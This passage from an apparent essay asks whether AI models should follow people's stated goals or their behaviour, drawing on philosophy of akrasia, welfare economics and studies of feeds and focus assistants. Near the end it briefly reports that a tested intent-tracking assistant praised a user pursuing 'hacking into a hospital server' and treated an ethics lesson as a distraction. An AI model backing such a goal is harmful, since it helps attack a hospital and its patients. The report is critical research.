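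If no behavior counts as evidence against a stated goal, the woman could change her mind in the second week and nothing she did would show it. She could tell the assistant that she now prefers noodles, but an assistant sufficiently convinced that her will is weak could attribute that to temptation too.

To avoid this, the assistant has to decide how likely weakness is before it looks at the evenings it wants to explain. It could base that estimate on her record with other goals or on evidence about people in general, and the estimate strongly affects the result. The even odds used earlier were generous to her. If the assistant had thought it only 10% likely that she was weak enough to order with probability 0.8, the probability of the cooking goal would have ended at about 18% rather than 51%. In the study by Hofmann and colleagues, people gave in to only about 17% of the desires they tried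 to resist, so a rate of 80% describes someone who has unusually poor self-control or who seldom tries to resist.

The assistant also has to limit when it blames weakness of will. If it assumes that the woman gives in only when noodles are close at hand, it should expect her to buy vegetables when she shops for the week ahead and to order less when the delivery app is down. Those predictions could turn out wrong. Suppose she plans Thursday's dinner on Sunday and chooses takeaway. The odds in favor of her stated goal of cooking then fall by a factor of nine, and the assistant's confidence in it drops from 51% to about 10%. The assistant could still defend the stated goal by assuming that her will is weak on Sundays too, four days before dinner, but then no choice she made could count as evidence against that goal.

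## Does the declared goal speak for the person?

Even if an assistant is sure that the woman meant what she said about cooking, it can be wrong about which goal she endorses. She may have picked the goal up from her mother, or she might drop it if she thought about it longer. Favoring what she said makes sense only if a sincere statement, made in a calm moment, usually shows what she stands by. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes one of two conflicting desires more truly a person's own, and their answers differ on whether to favor her statement or her order.

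### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for noodles, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Sometimes a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and thought nobody counts as a person without one.

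Frankfurt described two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and take the drug every time. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt says the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain and so makes it more truly his own. Because the two men behave the same way, anyone who relied on revealed preference would conclude that they prefer the same thing.

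If Frankfurt is right, the woman's order may express a desire that she has but doesn't want to act on. "I want to cook" might report only a first-order desire that competes with her desire for noodles, whereas "I wish I didn't want noodles every night" indicates which desire she wants to act on. But Frankfurt allows that people can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about their second-order desires, and that they may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking hard about them. If she can't resolve a conflict among her second-order desires, she may have no second-order volition, and then the assistant has no endorsed goal to find.

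In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked what gives second-order desires their authority. They are desires too, so adding one to a conflict only adds another conflicting desire. The woman might care as little about her wish not to want noodles as the wanton cares about his craving. If the wish needs a third-order desire to back it, that desire needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson called that arbitrary. If commitment is what matters, he argued, she could commit herself to cooking directly, without forming any desires about her desires. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt later admitted his account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure."

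### Desiring and valuing

Watson distinguished what a person desires from what she values. Her values are the ends and principles she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment," as defining a good and defensible life. These values and her factual beliefs together produce her judgment of what is best to do. Desires can move her without that judgment. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, although he sees nothing good in it. More often, people see some good in what they desire but want it more than they think it deserves. The woman probably wants noodles in this way, since she enjoys them and thinks enjoying dinner is worth something.

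This view gives stated goals a good deal of authority. Watson thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires they want to win. So "Cooking would be better" is the kind of statement that reveals a person's values, provided she is calm and isn't fooling herself. Watson also gives a reason to discount what she says at half past seven. Some desires affect a person's judgment only while they last, and she is likely to regret their influence once she is calm.

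But an upbringing can leave people with aversions that sound like values. Watson's example is a man who has learned to think that divorce is always wrong, and who still shrinks from it when he no longer sees any justification for his marriage. If the woman's mother thought takeaway was slovenly, "I ought to cook" could have a similar source. In that case, she would feel guilty about ordering whether or not she valued cooking.

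Her behavior matters on Watson's account too. Valuing something partly consists in wanting it, so if she never felt any inclination to cook, even when it was easy, that would count against her claim to value it. Watson later decided that his account was too rationalistic, and in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) he conceded that a person can judge something to be good without valuing it herself. The woman could agree that home cooking is the better way to live without caring much whether she lives that way.

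She may also hold more than one judgment about what is best. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can make two such judgments at once and is akratic if she acts on the less comprehensive one. At half past seven, the woman might think that ordering is best for tonight and that cooking is best for the month. The goal she stated in the morning deserves more weight if she took more into account when she set it. But at breakfast she can easily overlook how tired she will be by evening.

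### When the act is better than the judgment

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he becomes convinced that he should turn Jim in. If someone had asked Huck his goal as he set out in a canoe to do it, he would have said that he meant to hand Jim over. But when he meets two slave hunters, he tells them that the man on the raft is white.

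Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, call this inverse akrasia, because Huck acts against his best judgment and does better than if he had followed it. They think he responds to good moral reasons without believing that he is doing right, and that readers correctly take the lie as a sign of his good heart. They reject the idea of a "real self" made up of reflective reason or higher-order volitions. On their "whole self" theory, an act deserves more praise or blame the more deeply its motives are rooted in the person and the less they conflict with his other deep beliefs and desires. A stated goal therefore gets no special standing from being the result of reflection.

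Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is akratic. When Twain prepared the scene for a reading tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On this reading, Huck has no best judgment to act against when he lies. Holton suggests he instead breaks two resolutions, first his promise to keep Jim's secret and then his decision to betray him. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* attributes Huck's failure to his moral identity, which leaves him unmotivated to turn Jim in. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons philosophers have drawn from it.

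Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. Holton answers that an example in moral psychology should show how real people behave, and he finds it hard to believe that someone could treat Jim as an equal for so long without suspecting that this was right. On most of these readings, though, Huck's lie is a better guide to what he cares about than the plan he had announced, whether he was akratic, uncertain or incapable of betrayal.

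The woman's case differs from Huck's because nobody thinks ordering noodles is morally better than cooking. Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) offers a closer parallel. Emily has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the program, she feels restless, sad and unmotivated, and one day she quits on impulse, calling herself lazy. But her feelings were a response to good reasons for leaving that she hadn't recognized as such. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's claim that people like this can be more rational when they act against their best judgment than when they follow it.

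By her own standards, Emily's departure was a failure of self-control, but it was also good evidence of what she would endorse if she understood her situation better. Similarly, the woman's evening orders might be a response to something she overlooks in the morning, such as needing an hour without chores more than a home-cooked dinner.

### Self-control in the service of the wrong goal

People often take self-control to be the ability to do what one thinks best despite temptation. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, defines it more weakly, as aligning one's behavior with one's intention when another motive competes, whether or not the intention matches one's judgment about what is best. In an example from Alfred Mele, a youth named Bruce joins a burglary against his better judgment, under pressure from his friends, and then needs self-control to keep from running away. Koi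 adds the example of Jenny, a professional athlete who has decided that it would be best to retire because of her injuries but keeps training, with a strict diet and sleep schedule. Because of the pain, she needs more self-control than ever.

An assistant that saw Jenny's schedule would probably conclude that she was devoted to her sport. If she skipped a session, it might blame weakness of will and encourage her to go back. If she had intended to train that day, the assistant would be right, on Koi's definition, that her self-control had failed. But she thinks it best to skip the session, so the lapse is better evidence of the goal she endorses than the training is.

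The same reasoning applies to a person on a strict diet. Koi notes that one could describe a dieter who refuses cake as acting *against* her better judgment. She may value the taste of cake more than her diet, and the diet may itself be a temptation produced by social pressure to be thin. Koi doesn't claim that this is true of most dieters. The example shows that with enough imagination one can redescribe any act of self-control as serving or opposing what the person values, and Koi sees no principled reason to prefer one redescription to the other. The assistant therefore needs some idea of why the dieter wants to be thinner before it treats eating the cake as a lapse.

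A match between someone's words and actions doesn't prove that the goal is hers either. In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller imagines a version of Huck Finn who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. This Huck does what he judges right, but the judgment comes from his society and goes against what he cares about. Rudy-Hiller wants to show that people can deserve blame for acts that don't express who they really are. To explain how such a judgment can move someone, he distinguishes between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who accepts a norm connects it with something she cares about, while someone in its grip follows it because of peer pressure or habit. For example, someone may keep a kosher diet from childhood and then realize that the rules mean nothing to her.

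Suppose the woman resolved to cook because her partner complained about the cost of takeaway. She may feel bound by his norm without endorsing it, in which case ordering takeaway doesn't betray anything she values. But pleasing him may also be one of her goals. If so, cooking is only a means to it, and she might be just as glad to find a cheaper restaurant. Although the resolution is hers, an assistant that took it as a wish to become a cook would misunderstand her, so it helps to ask what a stated goal is for.

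### The skeptic about akrasia

Some economists deny that there is any conflict to explain. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), Bryan Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test. By this test, if threatening an alcoholic with a gun would make him stop drinking, he could have stopped all along and preferred not to, whereas no threat would stop a patient with Parkinson's disease from shaking. The woman would certainly cook at gunpoint, and she would probably cook if noodles cost $200. A skeptic would conclude that she prefers noodles at the usual price and says she wants to cook because admitting weakness sounds better than admitting she likes takeaway.

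The test shows that she was able to cook. But an akratic woman isn't under compulsion, so she would pass the test as easily as one who simply preferred noodles. Frankfurt's unwilling addict differs from her because his craving is too strong for him to resist.

A longer test, in which someone blocked all takeaway for a year, would separate the two women better. A woman who wanted to cook might be miserable for a month but later grateful, and she might keep cooking after the year ended. A woman who had preferred noodles all along would more likely resent the whole year and order on the first night she could. The skeptic can call both women's original orders preferences, but that description leaves out a difference that matters to anyone trying to help them.

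The skeptic also has trouble explaining why people would pay to put pressure on themselves, as the rickshaw drivers did when they gave up money for an incentive to stay sober. A few may have wanted to impress the researchers, but a poor man seems unlikely to give up money for that. People can also struggle with a habit that nobody else knows about, when they have no one to make excuses to.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the skeptical view further in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their addict plans consistently over his whole life. He knows smoking today will make him want to smoke more tomorrow, and he smokes because the pleasure is worth the consequences. The theory predicts that smokers will cut down when they expect cigarette prices to rise, and some evidence supports this. But in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that present-biased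 smokers who look ahead would also cut down. The evidence therefore rules out the view that smokers never think about the future, but leaves open whether those who do have a self-control problem.

The skeptics are surely right about some people, whose stated goals are only excuses. If they were right about everyone, no act would ever come from a failure of self-control, and the argument from weakness would fail. But people seek out commitments that require sacrifice, which makes that hard to believe.

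### What observers see as the true self

Asking other people which of two conflicting desires belongs to someone's true self doesn't reliably settle the matter, because their answers tend to reflect their own values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described a man whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflicted. Observers tended to identify his true self with whichever side they approved of, rather than consistently favoring reflection or impulse. Liberals, for instance, were more likely than conservatives to say that his attraction to other men, which he thought wrong, was part of his true self.

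Newman, De Freitas and Knobe extended this to weakness of will in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015). People tended to assume that everyone has a true self that calls them to behave well, and this assumption affected whether they thought a person had shown weakness of will. An observer who admires home cooking will therefore readily see the woman's order as a lapse, while one who thinks that women have spent enough time in kitchens may think she needs to get over her resolution.

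These experiments weaken any argument that relies on observers' reactions, including the case of Huckleberry Finn. Readers who abhor slavery will find Huck's true self in his lie, but the experiments suggest that they would have found it in his conscience if his conscience had been right. Emily's case is less affected, because few people have moral feelings about chemistry degrees. The experiments also don't show that nobody has an endorsed goal, since observers can be biased about a goal that a person really has.

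### Choosing between selves in welfare economics

Economists face the same question when they decide whether a policy makes people better off. Those who use the long-run criterion set β to 1, which favors the woman's morning preference. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel favor neither preference without further evidence. They distinguish the options a person has from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day. One option is unambiguously better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. The woman chooses cooking at breakfast and noodles at half past seven, so neither is unambiguously better.

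This criterion can still rank some options. Cooking was worth 1.2 to her in the morning and −1.2 in the evening, with noodles at 0. Suppose she also has a frozen dinner that takes 1 unit of effort to heat and brings a benefit of 5 the next day. It is worth 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.4 in the morning and −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2 in the evening. She would choose it over both cooking and noodles at either time, so by this criterion it is better for her, and nobody has to decide which of her selves is the real one.

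Bernheim and Rangel would set aside one of her choices if there were independent evidence that she had misunderstood her options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road and doesn't see a car coming from the right. He obviously didn't want to be hit. If the delivery app hid its fees until after she had paid, the assistant could ignore her order for similar reasons. But a craving isn't a misunderstanding, and the conflict between her two choices doesn't show which one is the mistake.

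In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attack the wider practice of working out what people would prefer if they made no errors. They say it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, she might still find whichever item she sees first more appealing, because that doesn't require an error of reasoning. Psychology gives no reason to expect that removing people's errors would leave a single consistent set of preferences.

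Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can discount choices that rest on mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent, because such choices are poor evidence of what would benefit the person. Bernheim accepts in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) that people may construct their preferences when they choose, but argues that one can still give less weight to choices made by someone who has misunderstood her options. Both replies work best for errors of fact and help less with a woman who knows exactly what she is ordering.

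But if she regards her evening orders as lapses, the assistant doesn't need a theory of her inner agent, because it is applying her own standard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism is much more damaging to an economist who fits a model with β below 1 to the behavior of millions of people and then declares that they are making a mistake.

### What is left of the argument

According to the argument from weakness, an act is poor evidence of a person's endorsed goal if it comes from a failure of self-control. Jenny and Emily are exceptions, so the premise should apply only when the intention the person failed to carry out reflected what she values. To discount the woman's order, an assistant must therefore show that she was sincere and lost control, and it also needs some reason to think that cooking matters to her, apart from her mother's opinions or her partner's complaints. Many people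 can easily give such a reason by saying that they want to save money or eat better.

The argument fails completely for someone who has no settled goal. The cafeteria customer and a person with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may both be in this position. We can learn something true about such a person from both her statement and her behavior, but not which goal she endorses, because she hasn't yet settled on one.

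### Signs of a lapse

Lasting regret is one sign that a person has failed to pursue a goal she holds. If the woman still wishes on Wednesday that she had cooked on Monday, her regret probably isn't just a reaction to feeling full. But regret can also come from a norm the person doesn't accept, as with the man who feels guilty at the thought of divorce. Huck felt terrible after protecting Jim, and he reckoned he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So it would help to know whether the woman also feels guilty on the evenings when she cooks, perhaps for neglecting her work. A rational addict could also regret having started but think he is right to continue now that he has the habit. And someone who has talked herself into an exception may feel no regret at all.

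Another sign that the goal speaks for her is that she reaffirms it whenever she is calm. This fits Watson's account of values, and it makes the goal less likely to be a passing mood. Emily, however, would have reaffirmed her plan to become a chemist in every calm moment until she quit. Calm people can also underestimate how hard an effort will be, because they don't have to make it yet. The woman's answer is better evidence if the assistant reminds her how she felt last night before asking, and better still if she would want to cook even if nobody ever knew about it.

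Failures that follow particular cues suggest that the situation is causing them. If a woman orders food only when the delivery app sends her a discount, and cooks happily when her phone is off, she probably hasn't abandoned her goal. But a cue can also remind someone of a good reason. Huck's resolve weakened when Jim called out to him as a trusted friend, and Emily was unhappiest where she worked. Some preferences also properly depend on circumstances. Watson observes that people value eating when food appeals to them, and a woman may simply like noodles only on cold evenings.

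Steps taken in advance, such as buying vegetables or deleting the app, show that she can act on the goal when temptation is absent, but not why she does. Jenny organizes her whole life around a sport she thinks she should leave, and a dieter driven by other people's ideals may clear every biscuit out of the house.

A person in the grip of a norm could easily regret her lapses, calmly reaffirm her goal and prepare carefully for it, because the norm would produce all three. An assistant shouldn't count these as three independent reasons to believe the goal is her own. It may learn more from how she feels when she succeeds. If the woman cooks every night for a month and dislikes it as much as Jenny dislikes training, the goal may never have been hers. If she enjoys it, that is some evidence that it was, although she may have come to like cooking only because she did it for a month.

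## What happens when systems follow declared goals instead of behavior?

Most social media companies rank posts by what people click, watch and share. If weakness of will makes this behavior a poor guide to what people endorse, a feed built from what they say they want should serve them better. Researchers have started to test such feeds, along with assistants that remind people of goals they have typed in. Most of the results favor following the stated goal, but in several of the studies the researchers also measured success by that goal.

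### How a well-meaning feed can go wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she knows it, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. She may love chips, or she may hope he will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, he could safely refill it. A company that relies on clicks and viewing time treats everything users consume like the salad, as something they want more of, so it can make them worse off even if it cares only about their happiness.

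Their model divides a person in two, much as Shefrin and Thaler's does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the person goes straight on to the next one, so system 2 can decide to leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1.

Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

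- *v* is how much system 2 values an item, on average, while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the person would have gained by spending the time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another. The average number of items it values is then 1/(1 − *q*).
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries the person on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

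The average number of items the person views is:

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Her average net benefit, as system 2 sees it, is:

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 values. The second part covers the items the user views after that, which have no value to system 2 and each lower her utility by *W*.

Suppose the woman opens a video app while she waits for her noodles. A video is worth 2 to her, the time it takes is worth 1, and she values five videos on average, so *q* is 0.8. The result depends on how moreish the videos are:

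| Chance that impulse carries her on (*p*) | Videos viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.9, an average visit would last 14 videos and leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away. A company that tracked only the length of her visits would think it was doing well as they grew from six videos to nine, and then wouldn't understand why she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that keeps people watching longest leaves them with no net benefit. In this example that level is 5/6, at which she watches ten videos. They also point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often those who used them most.

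Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the videos got more interesting, so that she valued eight of them instead of five, and *p* stayed at 0.5, she would again watch nine, but her net benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The length of her visits doesn't distinguish these two cases, just as the evenings of two women with the same β couldn't show which of them would be better off cooking.

A company also can't solve the problem by removing everything tempting. Suppose videos that are more moreish are also somewhat better, so that *v* rises steadily from 2 at *p* = 0 to 2.4 at *p* = 0.5 and keeps rising at the same rate. Her net benefit then increases from 5 to 6 over that range, because the extra quality outweighs the one video she watches against her better judgment. Her net benefit has fallen to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8, and at 0.9 she stays away as before. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore reject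 both the view that engagement is always a good sign and the view that appealing to impulse is always bad.

The model's designers openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's own. They also assume that she knows her habits well enough to predict how an average visit will turn out. A naive woman, who expected to stop when she'd had enough, would keep opening the app at a *p* of 0.9 and lose 4 each time, and the company would see visits of 14 videos and no one quitting. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much viewing is of this kind, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which suggests that it is common.

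If the model is right, a company needs some evidence that doesn't come from the visit. The obvious way to get it is to ask people what they want.

### Feeds built from what people say they want

The most direct test is a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). The researchers built systems that made recommendations in real time, based either on a person's actual preferences or on her ideal preferences, meaning what she would like to want. People who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off and were more likely to think their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, more likely to use it again, and more convinced that the company had their interests at heart.

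By the standard of revealed preference, the clicks would show that the ideal recommendations were slightly worse. The other results make that hard to believe, and they fit the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a person can watch less and get more out of it. However, feeling better off is self-reported, as are the ideals that shaped the recommendations. A person who wants to be someone who reads about science has a motive to say that a science article was time well spent, whether or not she enjoyed it. The result on willingness to pay may matter more in practice, because it gives companies a reason to accept fewer clicks.

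Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with in a feed and what they said they wanted to see. Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, engaging with it as they naturally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they would like to see similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they didn't engage more with reliable sources than with unreliable ones.

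Twenty of these people then arranged a feed from a set of 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A random order doesn't depend on popularity, so people must have tended to move popular posts down or leave them out. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed.

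Several features of the study make this gap look larger than it would be for most people. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who showed no gap between what they engaged with and what they said they wanted. The engagement feed reflected what a crowd had clicked on, whereas real feeds are tailored to their users. Participants also chose for someone else. The researchers had a good reason for this, since a person who arranges her own feed may want to look more serious than she is. But people may also be stricter about what others should read than about what they read themselves.

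Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, avoided the last two problems by reordering people's own Twitter/X feeds. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes achievement, caring and novelty. A language model labeled each post with the values it expressed. The researchers then ranked the posts by the weight each person gave those values, either in a questionnaire or by adjusting controls and watching the feed change.

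They compared 188 of these feeds with the original ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.06, so a post's position in someone's engagement feed was almost no help in predicting where it would rank by their stated values.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw both versions of their feed without labels and picked the one that matched their values. They could tell the two apart, though less reliably when they had combined several values. This shows that the values people stated changed their feeds in a way they could recognize. The researchers didn't set out to test whether people were better off as a result, and the experiments don't show that they were. Someone who gives caring a high weight may still be bored by forty posts about other people's kindness.

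The two studies differ on whether value-based feeds are unrelated to engagement feeds or opposed to them. The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues included conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan posts in their set of 15, which gave participants posts to rank lower. The other study used feeds that were already tailored to their owners.

### When the statement is too vague

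A system can follow a statement faithfully and still disappoint the person who made it, because she left something out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Afterwards, each person described the same feed again in one of two ways. Some answered questions from an AI interviewer, which asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what the posts should be like. Others wrote a second description by themselves, with instructions to think about the same things. A language model then built a feed from each description, and people compared their two feeds side by side:

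| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but the instructions made no clear difference. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds based on their first descriptions. These modest gains came from asking the same people about the same feed more carefully.

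People had often left out simple details. One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumors, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but hadn't said that this was northeast Ohio. Neither person had trouble with self-control. A company that saw them ignore the first feed might have concluded that they didn't really want sports scores or local news.

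Some people found that the interview made their feeds repetitive, and one who had asked for *Star Wars* content got less of it after adding other requests. The researchers drew on at most 20,000 posts for each feed, so a very specific description could rule out nearly everything worth reading. People may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favored it because they had worked harder on it.

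Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them straight into their answers. Those who had been interviewed also rated posts more harshly in general, including the posts in their first feed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made people think harder about what they wanted. If so, the interview partly created the preferences it was meant to discover, as Kanwal and Tran would expect. That isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who had never considered whether she wanted jokes in her news feed may be glad to be asked, but her answer is weaker evidence of what she wanted beforehand.

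Popowski and colleagues compared two sets of feeds that both followed stated preferences, so their results don't show whether either would beat a feed based on clicks. Of these studies, only the 2023 experiment compared how people felt after following their ideals with how they felt after following their behavior. But the interviews suggest how such a comparison could go wrong. If a company built a feed from one vague sentence, found that people disliked it and went back to counting clicks, it would have tested that sentence more than the idea of following stated preferences.

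### An assistant that watches the screen

A feed determines what people see first, but an assistant can also step in once they have strayed. Choi and colleagues built one called the Intent Assistant, which begins by asking the user to type what she intends to do. If she types "study," it might ask which subject and which materials. Every two seconds, a language model uses a screenshot, the application's name and the web address to score how far she has departed from her intention, from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or higher for four seconds, the assistant politely asks whether she would like to return to what she was doing. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until she does, then briefly praises her. She can dismiss the messages or mark them as mistaken.

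Twenty-two students and job seekers in South Korea, all of whom said their computers distracted them at least moderately, used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was the assistant, one asked for their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and one only recorded what they did.

| | Recording only | Plain reminders | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task | – | 0.166 | 0.104 |
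| Own rating of how well activity matched intention (1 to 5) | – | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Concentration (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Freedom from disruption (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

Sessions averaged about 46 minutes. At these rates, a person would spend roughly five minutes of a session off task with the Intent Assistant, and seven to eight with the reminders. She would also face more interruptions, which 41% of the participants complained about in interviews.

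The measure in the first row of the table is not fully independent of the assistant, because the same language model triggered the messages and classified whether a person was off task. In a separate test, the model missed about a quarter of the off-task moments, and participants marked 50 of the 161 messages they commented on as wrong. A person could therefore improve her score partly by learning what triggered the assistant's messages. Participants' own ratings went in the same direction, but they were only weakly related to the model's classifications, with a correlation of −0.20.

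A more basic problem is that the measure takes the stated intention as the standard. Suppose someone stops writing a report to answer a friend who has just lost her job. By this measure the writer is off task, and the assistant would have been more helpful if it had returned the writer to the report. One participant said that being told by the assistant not to get distracted while chatting with other people was impressive but also a bit concerning. The ratings that people gave their own sessions have the same limitation, since people were asked how well their activity had matched their intention. The study shows that the assistant helped people do what they had said they would do, but its design assumes that this was what they endorsed.

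The assumption is fairly safe here because the intentions were so recent. The woman with the noodles had ten hours to change her mind, whereas these people had usually typed their goal less than an hour before. They could also stop the session at any time and type a new goal. Someone who decides she would rather rest can say so, and the assistant will then treat "resting while watching YouTube" as the goal and a message from work as the distraction. It doesn't hold anyone to a general idea of productivity. But it would still have sent Emily, the reluctant chemist, polite messages directing her back to her textbook.

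This neutrality means the assistant can also support harmful goals. When the researchers entered "hacking into a hospital server" as the intention, the assistant praised the user for visiting the hospital's records page and treated a lesson on ethics as a distraction. Choi and colleagues propose adding a separate model to detect harmful intentions.

Some of the benefit seems to come simply from stating a goal. Participants reported concentrating better with the plain reminders than with the program that only recorded them, and 77% said in interviews that typing in their intention had helped. The comparison is shaky because there were only 22 participants, and they knew that one of the three programs contained an AI assistant. If the result holds up, asking people to state a goal changes their behavior even when nothing enforces it.

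### How strictly a limit should bind

People can ignore a polite message, and they often ignore the time limits on their phones. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) explain that self-control tools are difficult to design because people override limits when it's easy to, and get frustrated and uninstall the tool when they can't. They cite a project called HabitLab, in which people tended to start with demanding restrictions and drift towards easier ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin would call these people naive, because they always expected to go back to the demanding restrictions later.

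A strict limit can also enforce the wrong goal. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that 48% were trying to take more control of the time they spent there or planned to start within a month. Of the 817 changes people said they wanted to make, only 37% were about spending less time on YouTube. Another 28% were about watching more of something, such as educational videos, and 23% were about watching less of something. The researchers estimate that the screen-time tools built into phones help with only about 40% of people's goals. For example, if someone wants to watch fewer pranks and more chemistry lectures, a half-hour limit on the app blocks both.

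SwitchTube, an app built for the study, lets people watch YouTube videos in either of two modes. Explore mode opens with recommendations and plays one video after another. Focus mode opens with a search box, hides the recommendations unless the user turns them on, and stops after each video. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits used the app for one week in Explore mode only, one week in Focus mode only and one week in which they could switch between the two.

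People who could switch freely in and out of Focus mode generally reported a greater sense of control and more satisfaction, and felt that their use of the app fitted their goals better. This was despite free switching looking like a very weak commitment. A person who resolves to stay in Focus mode can leave with one tap, and on the present-bias model she will do so as soon as the recommendations tempt her. Many of the people who could switch liked to search first and browse afterwards, instead of seeing a page of recommendations before they had found what they came for.

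This makes sense if people often lose sight of a goal before they decide to abandon it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, Focus mode reduces the chance that impulse takes over in the first few seconds, while system 2 still has a specific goal. By the time the person switches to Explore mode, she may want to explore. Such a switch wouldn't do much for someone like the woman with the noodles, who opens the app knowing exactly what she is about to do.

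The experiment's temptations also differed from YouTube's real ones. YouTube's data restrictions prevented the researchers from personalizing recommendations, which probably made them easier to resist. But the researchers also deliberately made Explore mode worse by adding "viral" to every search, so someone who wanted to know how to cook a turkey might get a video of a dog cooking Thanksgiving dinner. Because this made Explore mode a poor fit for people's goals, comparing free switching with Focus mode is more informative. The success of the switch doesn't show that looser limits work in general, and Lukoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which stricter tools reduced screen time more.

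### Goals that an AI has written

The Intent Assistant and the Bluesky interviewer both helped people state their wishes more precisely. An assistant could go further and write the goals itself. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimized but Unowned*. They had 470 people reflect on the past year using guiding questions. Half then wrote three goals for themselves, and the others received three goals that a language model wrote from their reflections. The goals in both groups were meant to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date.

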